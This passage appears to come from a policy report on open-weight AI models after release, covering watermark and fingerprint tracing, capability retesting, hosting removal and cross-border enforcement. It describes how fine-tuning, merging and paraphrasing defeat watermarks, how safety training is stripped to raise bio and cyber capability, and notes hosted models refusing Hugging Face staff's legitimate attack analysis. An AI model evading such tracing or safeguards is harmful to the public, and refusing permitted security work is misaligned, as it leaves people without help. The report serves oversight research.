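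Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the people whose models are flagged. Sending 2,000 unnecessary security warnings does little harm, but deleting 2,000 innocent people's models would be a serious mistake. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as worse than a missed derivative, and their tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with a common origin. A developer could use a test that needs little computation to find candidates, then examine each one more closely before making a legal claim.

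### Fingerprints that a developer adds

The ancestry tests above use fingerprints that arise naturally in training. A developer can also add a fingerprint by making small, secret changes to the weights before release. Researchers often call these added fingerprints watermarks too, although the owner reads them from the weights, not from the model's output.

An added fingerprint can distinguish between copies of a model. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes fingerprints for models released to several licensees. Part of the fingerprint is in the router, the component that decides which sections of the model handle each word. After the router was compressed to 8 or 4 bits, the detector still read that part with a success rate of at least 96.9%. If a developer gives each approved recipient a copy with its own fingerprint, it can find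 out whose copy leaked. This suits gated downloads but doesn't work for an ordinary public release, in which everyone downloads the same file.

Several developers can also mark the same model in turn. In the *LineageMark* (2026) experiment, four successive owners each added a fingerprint to a model with 1.3 billion weights. The researchers recovered all four fingerprints completely after five kinds of light fine-tuning and after 8-bit compression. After 4-bit compression, they recovered more than 90% of each. The model was very small, and the fine-tuning changed few of its original weights, so heavier fine-tuning could damage the fingerprints more.

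### Watermarks in the text

A watermark can link a piece of text to a model even when nobody knows who ran the model or where. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. One common method uses a secret key to select a set of favoured tokens at each step and makes the model slightly more likely to choose them. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect that the text contains more favoured tokens than would be expected by chance.

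With a hosted model, the software that chooses the tokens can add the watermark. People who download the weights run their own software and can skip this step. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build the watermark into the weights, either by training the model to imitate a watermarked one or by altering some of the weights directly.

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether such watermarks survive the changes users commonly make. They put five watermarks into Meta's Llama 2 7B, modified the model in various ways and had each version write 100 passages. They set the detectors to a false-positive rate of 5%. Before any changes, the detectors recognised between 81% and 99% of the passages, depending on the watermark.

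Compression did little harm to detection, which stayed between 77% and 100% even at 4 bits. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) obtained similar results in *OpenStamp* with a newer watermark, which remained almost perfectly detectable after compression to 8 or 4 bits. This robustness is useful because many people run compressed versions on ordinary computers.

Merging damages watermarks more. When Gloaguen and colleagues mixed the watermarked model half and half with the original, detection ranged from 15% to 93%, depending on the watermark. The watermark that scored 93% depends on a component that standard models lack and that users can easily remove. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* by simulating a merge at every step of the watermark's training. For one common merging method, this raised detection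 after merging by an average of 25 percentage points, and by as much as 51, compared with a standard watermark. Hugging Face has more than 40,000 merged models, so this improvement would matter if developers adopted the technique.

Fine-tuning remains the biggest problem. After fairly brief fine-tuning on general web text, the five watermarks that Gloaguen and colleagues tested were detectable in only 9% to 48% of passages. At a false-positive rate of 5%, 9% is hardly better than chance. Scharff and colleagues' improved watermark was detectable in 98% of English passages before fine-tuning, but after the model was fine-tuned on mathematics or German, detection fell to about 15–25% for text like the fine-tuning data and 28–40% for other text.

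Bakshi and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. After they trained their watermarked model to follow instructions, the detector still recognised all of its news-style text, but only 70% of its answers to instructions. The lower figure is more relevant because people mostly use chatbots for such answers.

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) strengthened an existing watermark by training the model to write well while rewarding it for text in which the mark was easy to detect. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detection on news-style text rose from 79% to 96% for one model and from 71% to 98% for another. The stronger mark also lasted longer under light fine-tuning than two older marks, but it still faded.

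Rewriting the text can hide a watermark without any change to the model. Zhao and colleagues could still detect 84–85% of watermarked text after another program lightly paraphrased it, but only 25–27% after heavier paraphrasing. Bakshi and colleagues' watermark, designed to favour similar tokens in passages with similar meanings, was detectable in 91% of paraphrased passages from one model and 79% from another.

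MarkTune mathematically guarantees the chosen false-positive rate for any text written independently of the secret key. The newer detector from Bakshi and colleagues has no such guarantee, because typical scores for unwatermarked text vary with the text's source. That detector also works only while the developer keeps the original, unmarked weights secret, so it can't be added to a model whose original weights are already public.

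A watermark could help in the hospital case from the section on monitoring. If investigators recover text that the attacker's model wrote, the developer may be able to confirm that the text came from its model and report the incident. But the developer can't check text that nobody has found, and a match doesn't identify the person who ran the model. A watermark is also harder to embed when the model has little choice of words, which may be why Scharff and colleagues had more trouble with mathematics.

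Watermarks may have one advantage over ancestry tests based on weights, which is that they might reveal some distilled models. When Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked model to imitate a watermarked one of the same design, the new model picked up most of the watermark's strength. They tested this only with access to the watermarked model's full probabilities, which contain more information than its written answers.

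### Learning from misuse of hosted models

Tse and colleagues suggest that a developer can also treat misuse of hosted models as a clue to what people do with downloaded copies. If customers of Z.ai's hosted service start asking GLM-5.3 to write a new kind of scam message, the company has good reason to test what the published version can do.

Monitoring a hosted service can reveal types of misuse but not how common they are on downloaded copies. Suppose a hosted service finds 20 attempts at fraud in every million conversations. The developer doesn't know how many conversations take place on downloaded copies, so it can't calculate the number of attempts there. The rate is probably different too, since people who want to hide what they're doing tend to avoid hosted services.

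### How far tracing has come

Specialists consider these methods useful but immature. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview by the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that people can get around tracing techniques "with some effort", but that the techniques are still worthwhile, much as fingerprints are in criminal investigations. It says the main obstacle to adoption is building them into the websites that distribute models. It ranks two other measures, removing dangerous material from the training data and audits with full access to the model, among the most important for open-weight models.

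Casper and colleagues say that researchers still lack watermarks that survive a realistic series of changes, such as fine-tuning followed by compression, and standard tests for comparing watermarks. They add that mapping the ancestry of every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may be added each day. They also say that ancestry tests need to work on models that have been merged, distilled or deliberately disguised, and to measure how much each parent model contributed.

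The 2026 work on merges makes progress on one of these problems, and reading only small samples of the weights makes each comparison less work. Deliberate concealment looks much harder to address, because the person hiding a model's origin can often run the public tests on it before releasing it.

Casper and colleagues also consider proof of training, which uses cryptography to show that a developer trained a model in a particular way. Such a proof could give users a trustworthy record of a model's origin, but producing one for a large model currently takes far too much computing power. They found no mention of a method for tracing models in any of the developers' documentation they read.

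### The case for a model that nobody watches

Many people choose open-weight models partly because the developer can't see their prompts. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and a journalist can search leaked documents without revealing them to a provider that might receive a court order. Tse and colleagues count privacy and offline use among the main benefits of open weights. People who run a model on a computer without an internet connection don't have to trust a developer's promise not to keep their prompts, as customers of a hosted model do.

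Criminals benefit from the same privacy, but a requirement to report prompts to the developer would do little to stop them, since they could remove the reporting software or use an older model without it. Developers would mostly be monitoring people who had no reason to avoid it. Monitoring how people use private copies is therefore hard to justify, even if a developer could find a way to do it.

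The privacy objection is much weaker against tests of models that people have chosen to publish. Comparing a public derivative with the models it may be based on reveals nothing about anyone's conversations. An ordinary watermark is also fairly harmless, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same one, so it identifies the model but not the user.

A developer could give each registered user a copy of the model that marks its text with a different key. Zhao and colleagues found that their detector rarely confused text made with different keys, so the developer could link an anonymous pamphlet to the person who downloaded the copy that generated it. This might help to catch a fraudster, but a government could use the same records to find a dissident.

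## Testing again what a published model can do

Capability monitoring requires no information about who has copies of a model or what they do with them. A tester loads the weights, gives the model a series of tasks and scores the results. If the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can do this.

### Testing without the developer's permission

Someone who tests a hosted model depends on its developer, who can close the tester's account, change the model between tests or leave on safeguards that hide its abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well it could carry out cyberattacks. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*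 (2026), they ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

Publishing the weights removes these limits and lets testers repeat each other's work, since the file stays the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists fixed versions and reproducible tests among the advantages of evaluating open-weight models. If two laboratories get different scores, they can confirm that they used the same weights and then look for the cause in their methods.

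Hardware still limits who can do this. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed, so even a version compressed to 4 bits per weight would take up about 1.4 terabytes.

### Why fixed weights do not mean fixed capability

The published file never changes, but people keep finding ways to make the model more capable. They can fine-tune it, give it tools such as a web browser, let it work on a problem for longer, or combine it with other models that plan or check its work. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including using more computing power at run time. Users can apply many of these techniques to a model they have downloaded.

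*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release. One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored about 0% because it always refused, so the score didn't show what the model knew. After the team fine-tuned it to comply and to make better use of a web browser, it scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate figure for human experts.

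More computing at run time can also greatly increase what a model can do. In May 2026, AISI was measuring the length of cybersecurity tasks that the leading hosted models could complete with up to 2.5 million tokens per task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's view that without this limit, the models would succeed too often for AISI to calculate a reliable figure.

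The gain depends on the model and the task. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer the same biology questions many times and took the most common answer, but its scores did not improve. A tester therefore has to try several methods before concluding that a model has reached its limit.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues wanted to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a capable attacker modified it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then modified the model themselves, as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

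OpenAI first trained the model to comply with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. It released neither version, and the paper describes the training only in outline.

The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

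In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. But on most tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser. On four more tests, which the non-profit SecureBio helped run, the modified model on average did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

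The cybersecurity training had little effect. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early, and the extra cybersecurity training did not fix these.

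According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably exaggerated the risk that gpt-oss added, because the team did not also fine-tune those models for harm. But the team had little specialist training data and used fairly simple tools, so a better-prepared attacker might have made gpt-oss more capable of harm than the team did. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, though outsiders can now repeat the exercise with the published weights if they can afford it.

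Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models already make possible. Suppose five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 4 points higher on a dangerous skill than the best one already available. Each can reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they raise the score by 20 points. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit on risk.

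These results describe the models of August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### How many developers do this

Few developers test their models in ways suited to open release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. It proposes four evaluation approaches that address the particular risks of published weights. Developers had used all four for only one family, and had used none for most of the others.

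Testing methods are also unsettled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that tests under malicious fine-tuning are uncommon and that it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously. If a law required only a "worst-case test", developers could choose how much effort to put into the attack. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers specify the attacker in advance, including skills, money, organisation and time. Readers could then see whether a result was reassuring because the model was safe or because the assumed attacker was weak.

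### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

Outsiders have more often tested models roughly as their developers released them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier hosted models. AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, along with simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a long attack by itself. The attack on one network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

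| Open-weight model | On the short tasks | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier |

AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best of its time. AISI considers the evidence from simulated networks weaker than the evidence from short tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks.

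AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it did not try to optimise their performance. Unlike OpenAI's worst-case study, its comparison shows what the models could do with ordinary tools, and a determined user could probably get better performance from them.

The comparison was out of date six days later, when UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected organisations.

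Later evidence also points to a fairly small gap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the lag in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026. In November, the testing company Vals had models attack simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the hosted GPT-6-Sol, and the lower price lets a user make many more attempts.

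### Which of thousands of derivatives to test

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that someone can remove a model's safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing, and that no mechanism ensures anyone tests the modified model before people use it. As people modify models that others have already modified, the models in use become less like the one the developer tested.

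Testing every derivative is unrealistic. At the prices AISI gives, one full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. Ten attempts with each of 1,000 derivatives would therefore cost about $460,000 for a single simulated network, not counting any further fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues call for shared infrastructure to test models at this scale, perhaps using ancestry tests.

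A good worst-case test of the original model can make most later testing of its derivatives unnecessary. It is meant to estimate the most that people could get out of the weights with a given budget, so it should already cover a hobbyist's version with the refusals removed. Testers can then concentrate on derivatives that go beyond what the original test assumed, such as models trained with a very large budget or rare specialist data, and merges with another capable model. A derivative that many people download also deserves its own test, because any mistake in the original estimate would matter more.

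Under EU law, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version, with their own duties, if the change is significant enough. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power. The people who make the most worrying versions will therefore usually have no duty to test them, which leaves the testing to the original provider or to outsiders.

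### What should trigger a new test

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model after a material change in its training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. The developer makes most of these changes itself, but once the weights are public, other people make many of the changes that matter, and a provider has to look for them.

| What has changed | Who is likely to notice | What to test |
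|---|---|---|
| A new tool makes the model much more effective | Anyone who follows the software | The original weights with the new tool |
| A powerful or specialised derivative becomes popular | Hosts, researchers and the provider | The derivative |
| Fine-tuning becomes cheaper or more effective | Developers and government institutes | The original model's worst case |
| Someone uses the model to cause serious harm | Investigators, then the provider | The ability that contributed to the harm |

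Some changes will go unnoticed, so a fixed date for retesting is a useful backup. The six-monthly updates in the EU's code of practice could serve this purpose. But six months is a long time, given AISI's estimate that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind leading hosted models.

There is also less need to retest a model as better ones appear. Once Kimi K3 was public, attackers had less reason to use GLM-5.2, and defenders would have learned less from retesting it. Testers with limited money should generally start with the strongest models that anyone can download, then add weaker ones that are much cheaper to run or easier to modify.

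### Who pays

Many organisations can afford to run ordinary tests of a published model. A worst-case test like OpenAI's costs far more, because it needs specialist data, biologists or security experts, and a great deal of computing. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model has to pay for its own evaluations. These can reasonably include repeat tests after release, since the provider chose to publish the model and already has the expertise.

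EU law also limits how much a regulator can demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that if two tests are equally effective, the regulator should prefer the less burdensome one. It asks researchers to record what their tests cost as well as how well they work, so that regulators can compare them. For a published model, a provider could reasonably argue for running cheap tests often and repeating the full worst-case study only when one of them gives cause for concern.

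Leaving all retesting to providers would be a problem because a provider has little incentive to look hard for bad news about a model it can't take back, and each provider will tend to use different tests. Public bodies such as AISI and CAISI can test every model on the same tasks. Once the weights are public, they also don't need the provider's cooperation, which is useful when the developer is in another country or has stopped maintaining the model.

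### What a bad result is good for

If a new test shows that a published model has become good at attacking hospital networks, the provider can't recall the copies, but other people can still act on the result.

Organisations can use the gap between hosted and open-weight models to improve their defences. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, because testing a leading hosted model gives some idea of what anyone may soon be able to download. In December 2026, AISI reported that two hosted OpenAI models had taken over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while an older model had failed every time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to review their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, defenders have until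 about the middle of 2027 to prepare, though AISI does not predict that the gap will stay the same.

A test of a model that is already public gives no such head start, because attackers may be using the model by the time the result appears. The warning still helps hospitals that have not yet fixed their systems, and they can use it to judge how urgent the work is. Defenders can also run the same model against their own networks to find weaknesses before attackers do.

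Businesses that use the model also need to know about some results. If new tests show that ordinary fine-tuning weakens its safeguards, a company with a customer service chatbot can test its own version and add filters. Such a warning works well for a company that wants to avoid the harm, but it does nothing to stop criminals and may help them choose a model. Testers can reduce that danger by publishing scores and general conclusions without the methods, as Wallace and colleagues did.

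A developer can use the result when deciding whether to release the weights of its next model. If the published model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer knows its earlier tests were too weak and can hold back those weights until it has better tests.

No one is obliged to act on a warning, however. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights. They reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot published the weights anyway. That may have been defensible, since the model was well behind the best hosted ones, but no rule required the company to justify its decision.

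Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian parliamentarians in February 2026 that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". One reason is that a test makes a limited number of attempts, while an attacker with the weights can keep trying. A model that succeeds at an attack 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

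Tse and colleagues say that if a model becomes unacceptably dangerous after release, the response has to shift from the developer to the organisations that distribute and use it. Hosts are the most important, because a test result can give them grounds to stop offering the model or a derivative.

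## What hosting companies can monitor and remove

After a developer has published a model's weights, other companies can still end some users' access to it. Hugging Face, its Chinese counterpart ModelScope and GitHub store models or code for download. Together AI, Fireworks and Amazon run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them. Hugging Face also runs some models and, according to AI Forensics (2026), has 1.5 million "Spaces", demonstrations that let people try models in a web browser.

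### Sites that store weights

A storage site can see who uploads a file and which accounts or internet addresses download it, but not what people do with it afterwards. It can delete the file, close the uploader's account and use checksums to block identical copies. Even a small change to the file changes its checksum, so the site would need model fingerprints to recognise most derivatives.

Hugging Face also supports gated downloads, including manual approval of each applicant, as a demonstration page called *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* shows.

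Hugging Face's rules give it wide discretion to remove content, so it could delete a withdrawn model without waiting for a court order. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* notes that users must reduce the risks before uploading anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company may remove content, close accounts and extend its moderation as the technology changes. Its terms of service also allow removal at its sole discretion. ConductAtlas found no appeal process in that clause, although the content policy has a channel for disputes.

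*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that Hugging Face automatically scans every upload for malware and leaked passwords or keys, more thoroughly than any other site in the comparison. A model that is good at planning cyberattacks contains no malware, so it would pass these scans. To detect that danger, a hosting site has to test the model or rely on someone else's tests.

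Hosting companies can be slow to remove models, even after people report them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites evidence that Hugging Face left some rule-breaking models online for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. In July 2026, the European Commission said it was examining a report that the site gave access to tools for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

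Removing a model from one site also has limited effect if other sites keep it. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models whose descriptions advertised uses that major sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. About 41% had copies or listings on more than one site, and 12% remained accessible after the site where they first appeared banned them. Many of the banned models remained available through CivArchive, which has no content policy and mostly links to files stored elsewhere.

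These figures cover image models, three-quarters of which are sexual, so they may not apply to a large text model. They also depend on what uploaders chose to write. Wang and colleagues found only 20 such models on ModelScope and 621 on Hugging Face, but those counts could reflect the size of each collection or the search terms as much as the quality of moderation.

GitHub matters mainly because it hosts software that people use with models. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 projects there that used the image models in their collection. Since 2024, GitHub has prohibited projects designed to create non-consensual intimate images. Removing such a project makes the model harder to use but does not remove its weights.

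### Companies that run the models

A company that runs an open-weight model has much the same control over its customers as a developer has over users of a model it hosts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor or control models in use, drawing on the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. Vertex AI and Bedrock also run other developers' models. For 15 of the 20 methods, at least one major provider already had the basic technology in commercial use.

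Ansari warns that the technology for a control can exist without giving regulators a control they can rely on. A dishonest host could misreport which model it runs. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but a host's own filters and account limits keep working. Ansari rated none of the 20 methods adequate against a highly capable host backed by a state.

Hosts also differ in how long they keep records. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but approved business customers can have their content excluded. Google's documentation gives a standard period of 90 days on Vertex AI and 60 days for certain models under a special safety agreement.

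A host may also be running thousands of derivatives. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports Fireworks' claim that over 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. An order to remove a named model would therefore miss most of its traffic unless it also covered derivatives. Fireworks is well placed to find them if it records which base model each customer started from.

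A developer can use its licence to gain some influence over large hosts. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially, if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Moonshot could use that agreement to require the host to report incidents and stop running a withdrawn version. The condition doesn't cover companies that only pass requests on to other hosts or that run the model only for themselves.

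The security review in Z.ai's GLM-5.3 licence applies only to companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, according to Interconnects. This excludes most specialist hosts. Neither condition automatically gives the developer access to customers' prompts.

### How much use is hosted

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of open-weight use that passes through hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that businesses often use open-weight models as hosted services, but their data come only from requests to such services. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out that figures from OpenRouter, which directs users' requests to many hosts, also miss models running on people's own machines, where small models are particularly practical.

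Hosting companies report very large volumes of traffic. Constellation Research reports that Together AI's traffic grew in nine months from about 30 billion tokens a month to more than 400 trillion. Fireworks says it handles over 40 trillion tokens a day. If nine-tenths of those are customers' input, Fireworks generates about 4 trillion tokens of output a day. A home computer running nonstop at ten tokens a second would generate 864,000 a day, so matching Fireworks' output would take about 4.6 million such computers.

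This suggests that hosts account for most use of large open-weight models, measured by the amount of text. It is much weaker evidence of how many people use hosts, since one company's automated system can produce more text than thousands of individuals. These figures may also leave out a good deal of use by businesses with their own data centres.

### What it takes to run a model privately

Hardware is one reason to expect large models to be mostly hosted. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) describes limited memory on graphics chips as a key barrier for organisations that want to run models themselves. The memory must hold the model's weights and each user's conversation. The table gives approximate figures for the weights alone.

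| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can run it at a useful speed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 4 bits per weight | At least 1,400 GB | A server with eight of AMD's 288 GiB chips |
| Kimi K3, heavily compressed | 861 GB | A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips |
| GLM-5.3, standard version | 743 GB | A server with eight H200 chips |
| GLM-5.3, 4 bits per weight | 372 GB | Four H200 chips |
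| A model with 15 billion weights, 4 bits per weight | 7.5 GB | An ordinary gaming computer |

AMD says the first of these servers has more than enough memory for Kimi K3's weights. In *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally*, Featherless considers the 861 GB version the smallest worth using, because stronger compression damages the model's coding ability too much. Users who can accept slow output can keep the weights in ordinary computer memory instead, but Featherless calculates a theoretical maximum of about 11 tokens a second and expects much less in practice.

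Enthusiasts can run somewhat smaller models at home. Codersera's *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally* (2026) describes a computer with four used graphics cards, which together cost $5,000 to $7,000. The computer should run a heavily compressed GLM-5.2 at three to nine tokens a second. At five tokens a second, a 2,000-token answer would take nearly seven minutes. That is slow for conversation but may be acceptable to a criminal who leaves the machine running overnight.

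Renting a server is faster. Spheron's *GLM-5.3 GPU Cloud* (2026) lists a server that can run the standard GLM-5.3 for $38.96 an hour, or about $935 a day. In Spheron's example, which uses a cheaper August rate, a self-run model costs about $33 per million tokens, while Z.ai's API charges $4.40 per million output tokens. Hosts can charge less partly because they serve many customers at once. But someone who wants to hide prompts from a host may find the extra cost worthwhile, especially for a short attack.

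### What a removal order would reach

If 80% of a model's use passes through hosts, and hosts handling 90% of that use obey an order to stop running the model, the order affects 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of all use. The remaining 28% consists of 20 percentage points on machines that users own or rent and 8 percentage points with hosts that ignore the order.

The order may reach far fewer of the people it was meant to stop, because someone planning a crime has reason to avoid a host that keeps records. The next table uses invented figures to show how large this effect could be.

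| Users | Share who use hosts | Share of these whose host complies | Share the order reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Unskilled people misusing the model | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Criminals who take care to hide | 20% | 50% | 10% |

If half of the unskilled misusers who lose access find another copy, the share of that group that stays cut off falls from 56% to 28%. If the model has a million users, including 1,000 careful criminals, the order cuts off about 720,000 people to stop 100 of those criminals. Most of the other people who lose access could switch to a different model, but some would have to rebuild a product first.

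The remaining 28% also includes people with legitimate purposes. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff asked leading hosted models for help analysing the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers.

Still, some misusers rely on models that a company hosts. Wang and colleagues found two companies offering API access to 3,930 of the image models that the researchers had classified as harmful. A removal order against those companies would affect their customers immediately, and some customers would lack the skill or equipment to run the models themselves. Like deleting a download page, a removal order is likely to work best against casual misuse and accidental harm.

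### Customer checks and incident reports

Some proposals would require hosts to identify their customers, much as banks must. Tse and colleagues argue that distribution platforms and the companies that run models must take over customer checks and use monitoring. Ansari discusses an earlier proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require customer checks by cloud companies that supply computing for advanced AI development.

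Hosting companies can more easily check a customer who signs a large contract to rent thousands of chips for training a model than one who sends a few prompts. The latter may create an account in minutes and spend less than a dollar. Major hosts already link requests to accounts, but a working email address and payment card don't prove who is using the account. A workable compromise would be to check only customers who rent enough hardware for the most capable models, or who ask to run a version without safeguards.

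Cost is a serious objection to checking everyone. If a check costs $10, the host spends what a customer would pay Z.ai for about 2.3 million output tokens from GLM-5.3. Large companies can spread the cost of compliance staff over many customers, so strict rules could drive out smaller hosts. That would weaken the competition that, according to the Manhattan Institute, keeps the price of running open models close to the cost of computing.

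Customers' privacy is harder to protect once a host has verified their identity, because its logs then show what a named person asked. If a law made hosts keep every prompt for years, more organisations would run models themselves, and hosts could monitor less of the models' use. Checking identity without storing prompts for long would be less intrusive, but also less useful to investigators.

Users may also move to hosts with weaker rules. Wang and colleagues observed a mass migration of image models from Civitai to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its policy. Moving a hosted service costs more than moving files or links because the new host needs servers. A rule on running large models should therefore be harder to escape than a rule on storing them, although a rule in one country can't prevent a foreign company from buying the servers.

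Requiring hosts to report incidents would provide information that the developer doesn't have. If the attacker in the hospital example used a host, that host might have the prompts the developer needs for its root cause analysis. Reporting alone wouldn't be enough if the host deleted its logs after 30 days and investigators took 40 days to identify it. The law could also require hosts to preserve relevant records as soon as they suspect a serious incident, without making them keep everyone's prompts indefinitely.

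The EU's Digital Services Act already sets lighter duties for storage sites. A site must let people report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it learns of such content and fails to act quickly. It has no general duty to monitor what users upload. But a dangerous AI model isn't necessarily illegal, so these rules work best when another law or an official decision makes clear that nobody may supply it.

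### Enforcement across borders

The AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before offering a general-purpose model there. The Act's open-source exemption also covers this duty, except for systemic-risk models. The representative checks and keeps documents, answers the AI Office's questions and cooperates with it. This gives regulators someone to contact about a provider in China or the United States.

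*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels research institute CEPS, argues that the requirement means little once a model spreads through copies the representative doesn't control. It cites Italy, which banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours while people could still download the weights from Hugging Face and elsewhere.

Italy's ban on DeepSeek is an imperfect test, because the country's data protection authority was acting against the company's handling of personal data. A person who runs the weights privately doesn't send that data to DeepSeek, so the authority didn't need to have the weights removed to fix the problem. The case shows that restricting an app leaves the weights available, but not what would happen if regulators ordered the major storage sites to remove them.

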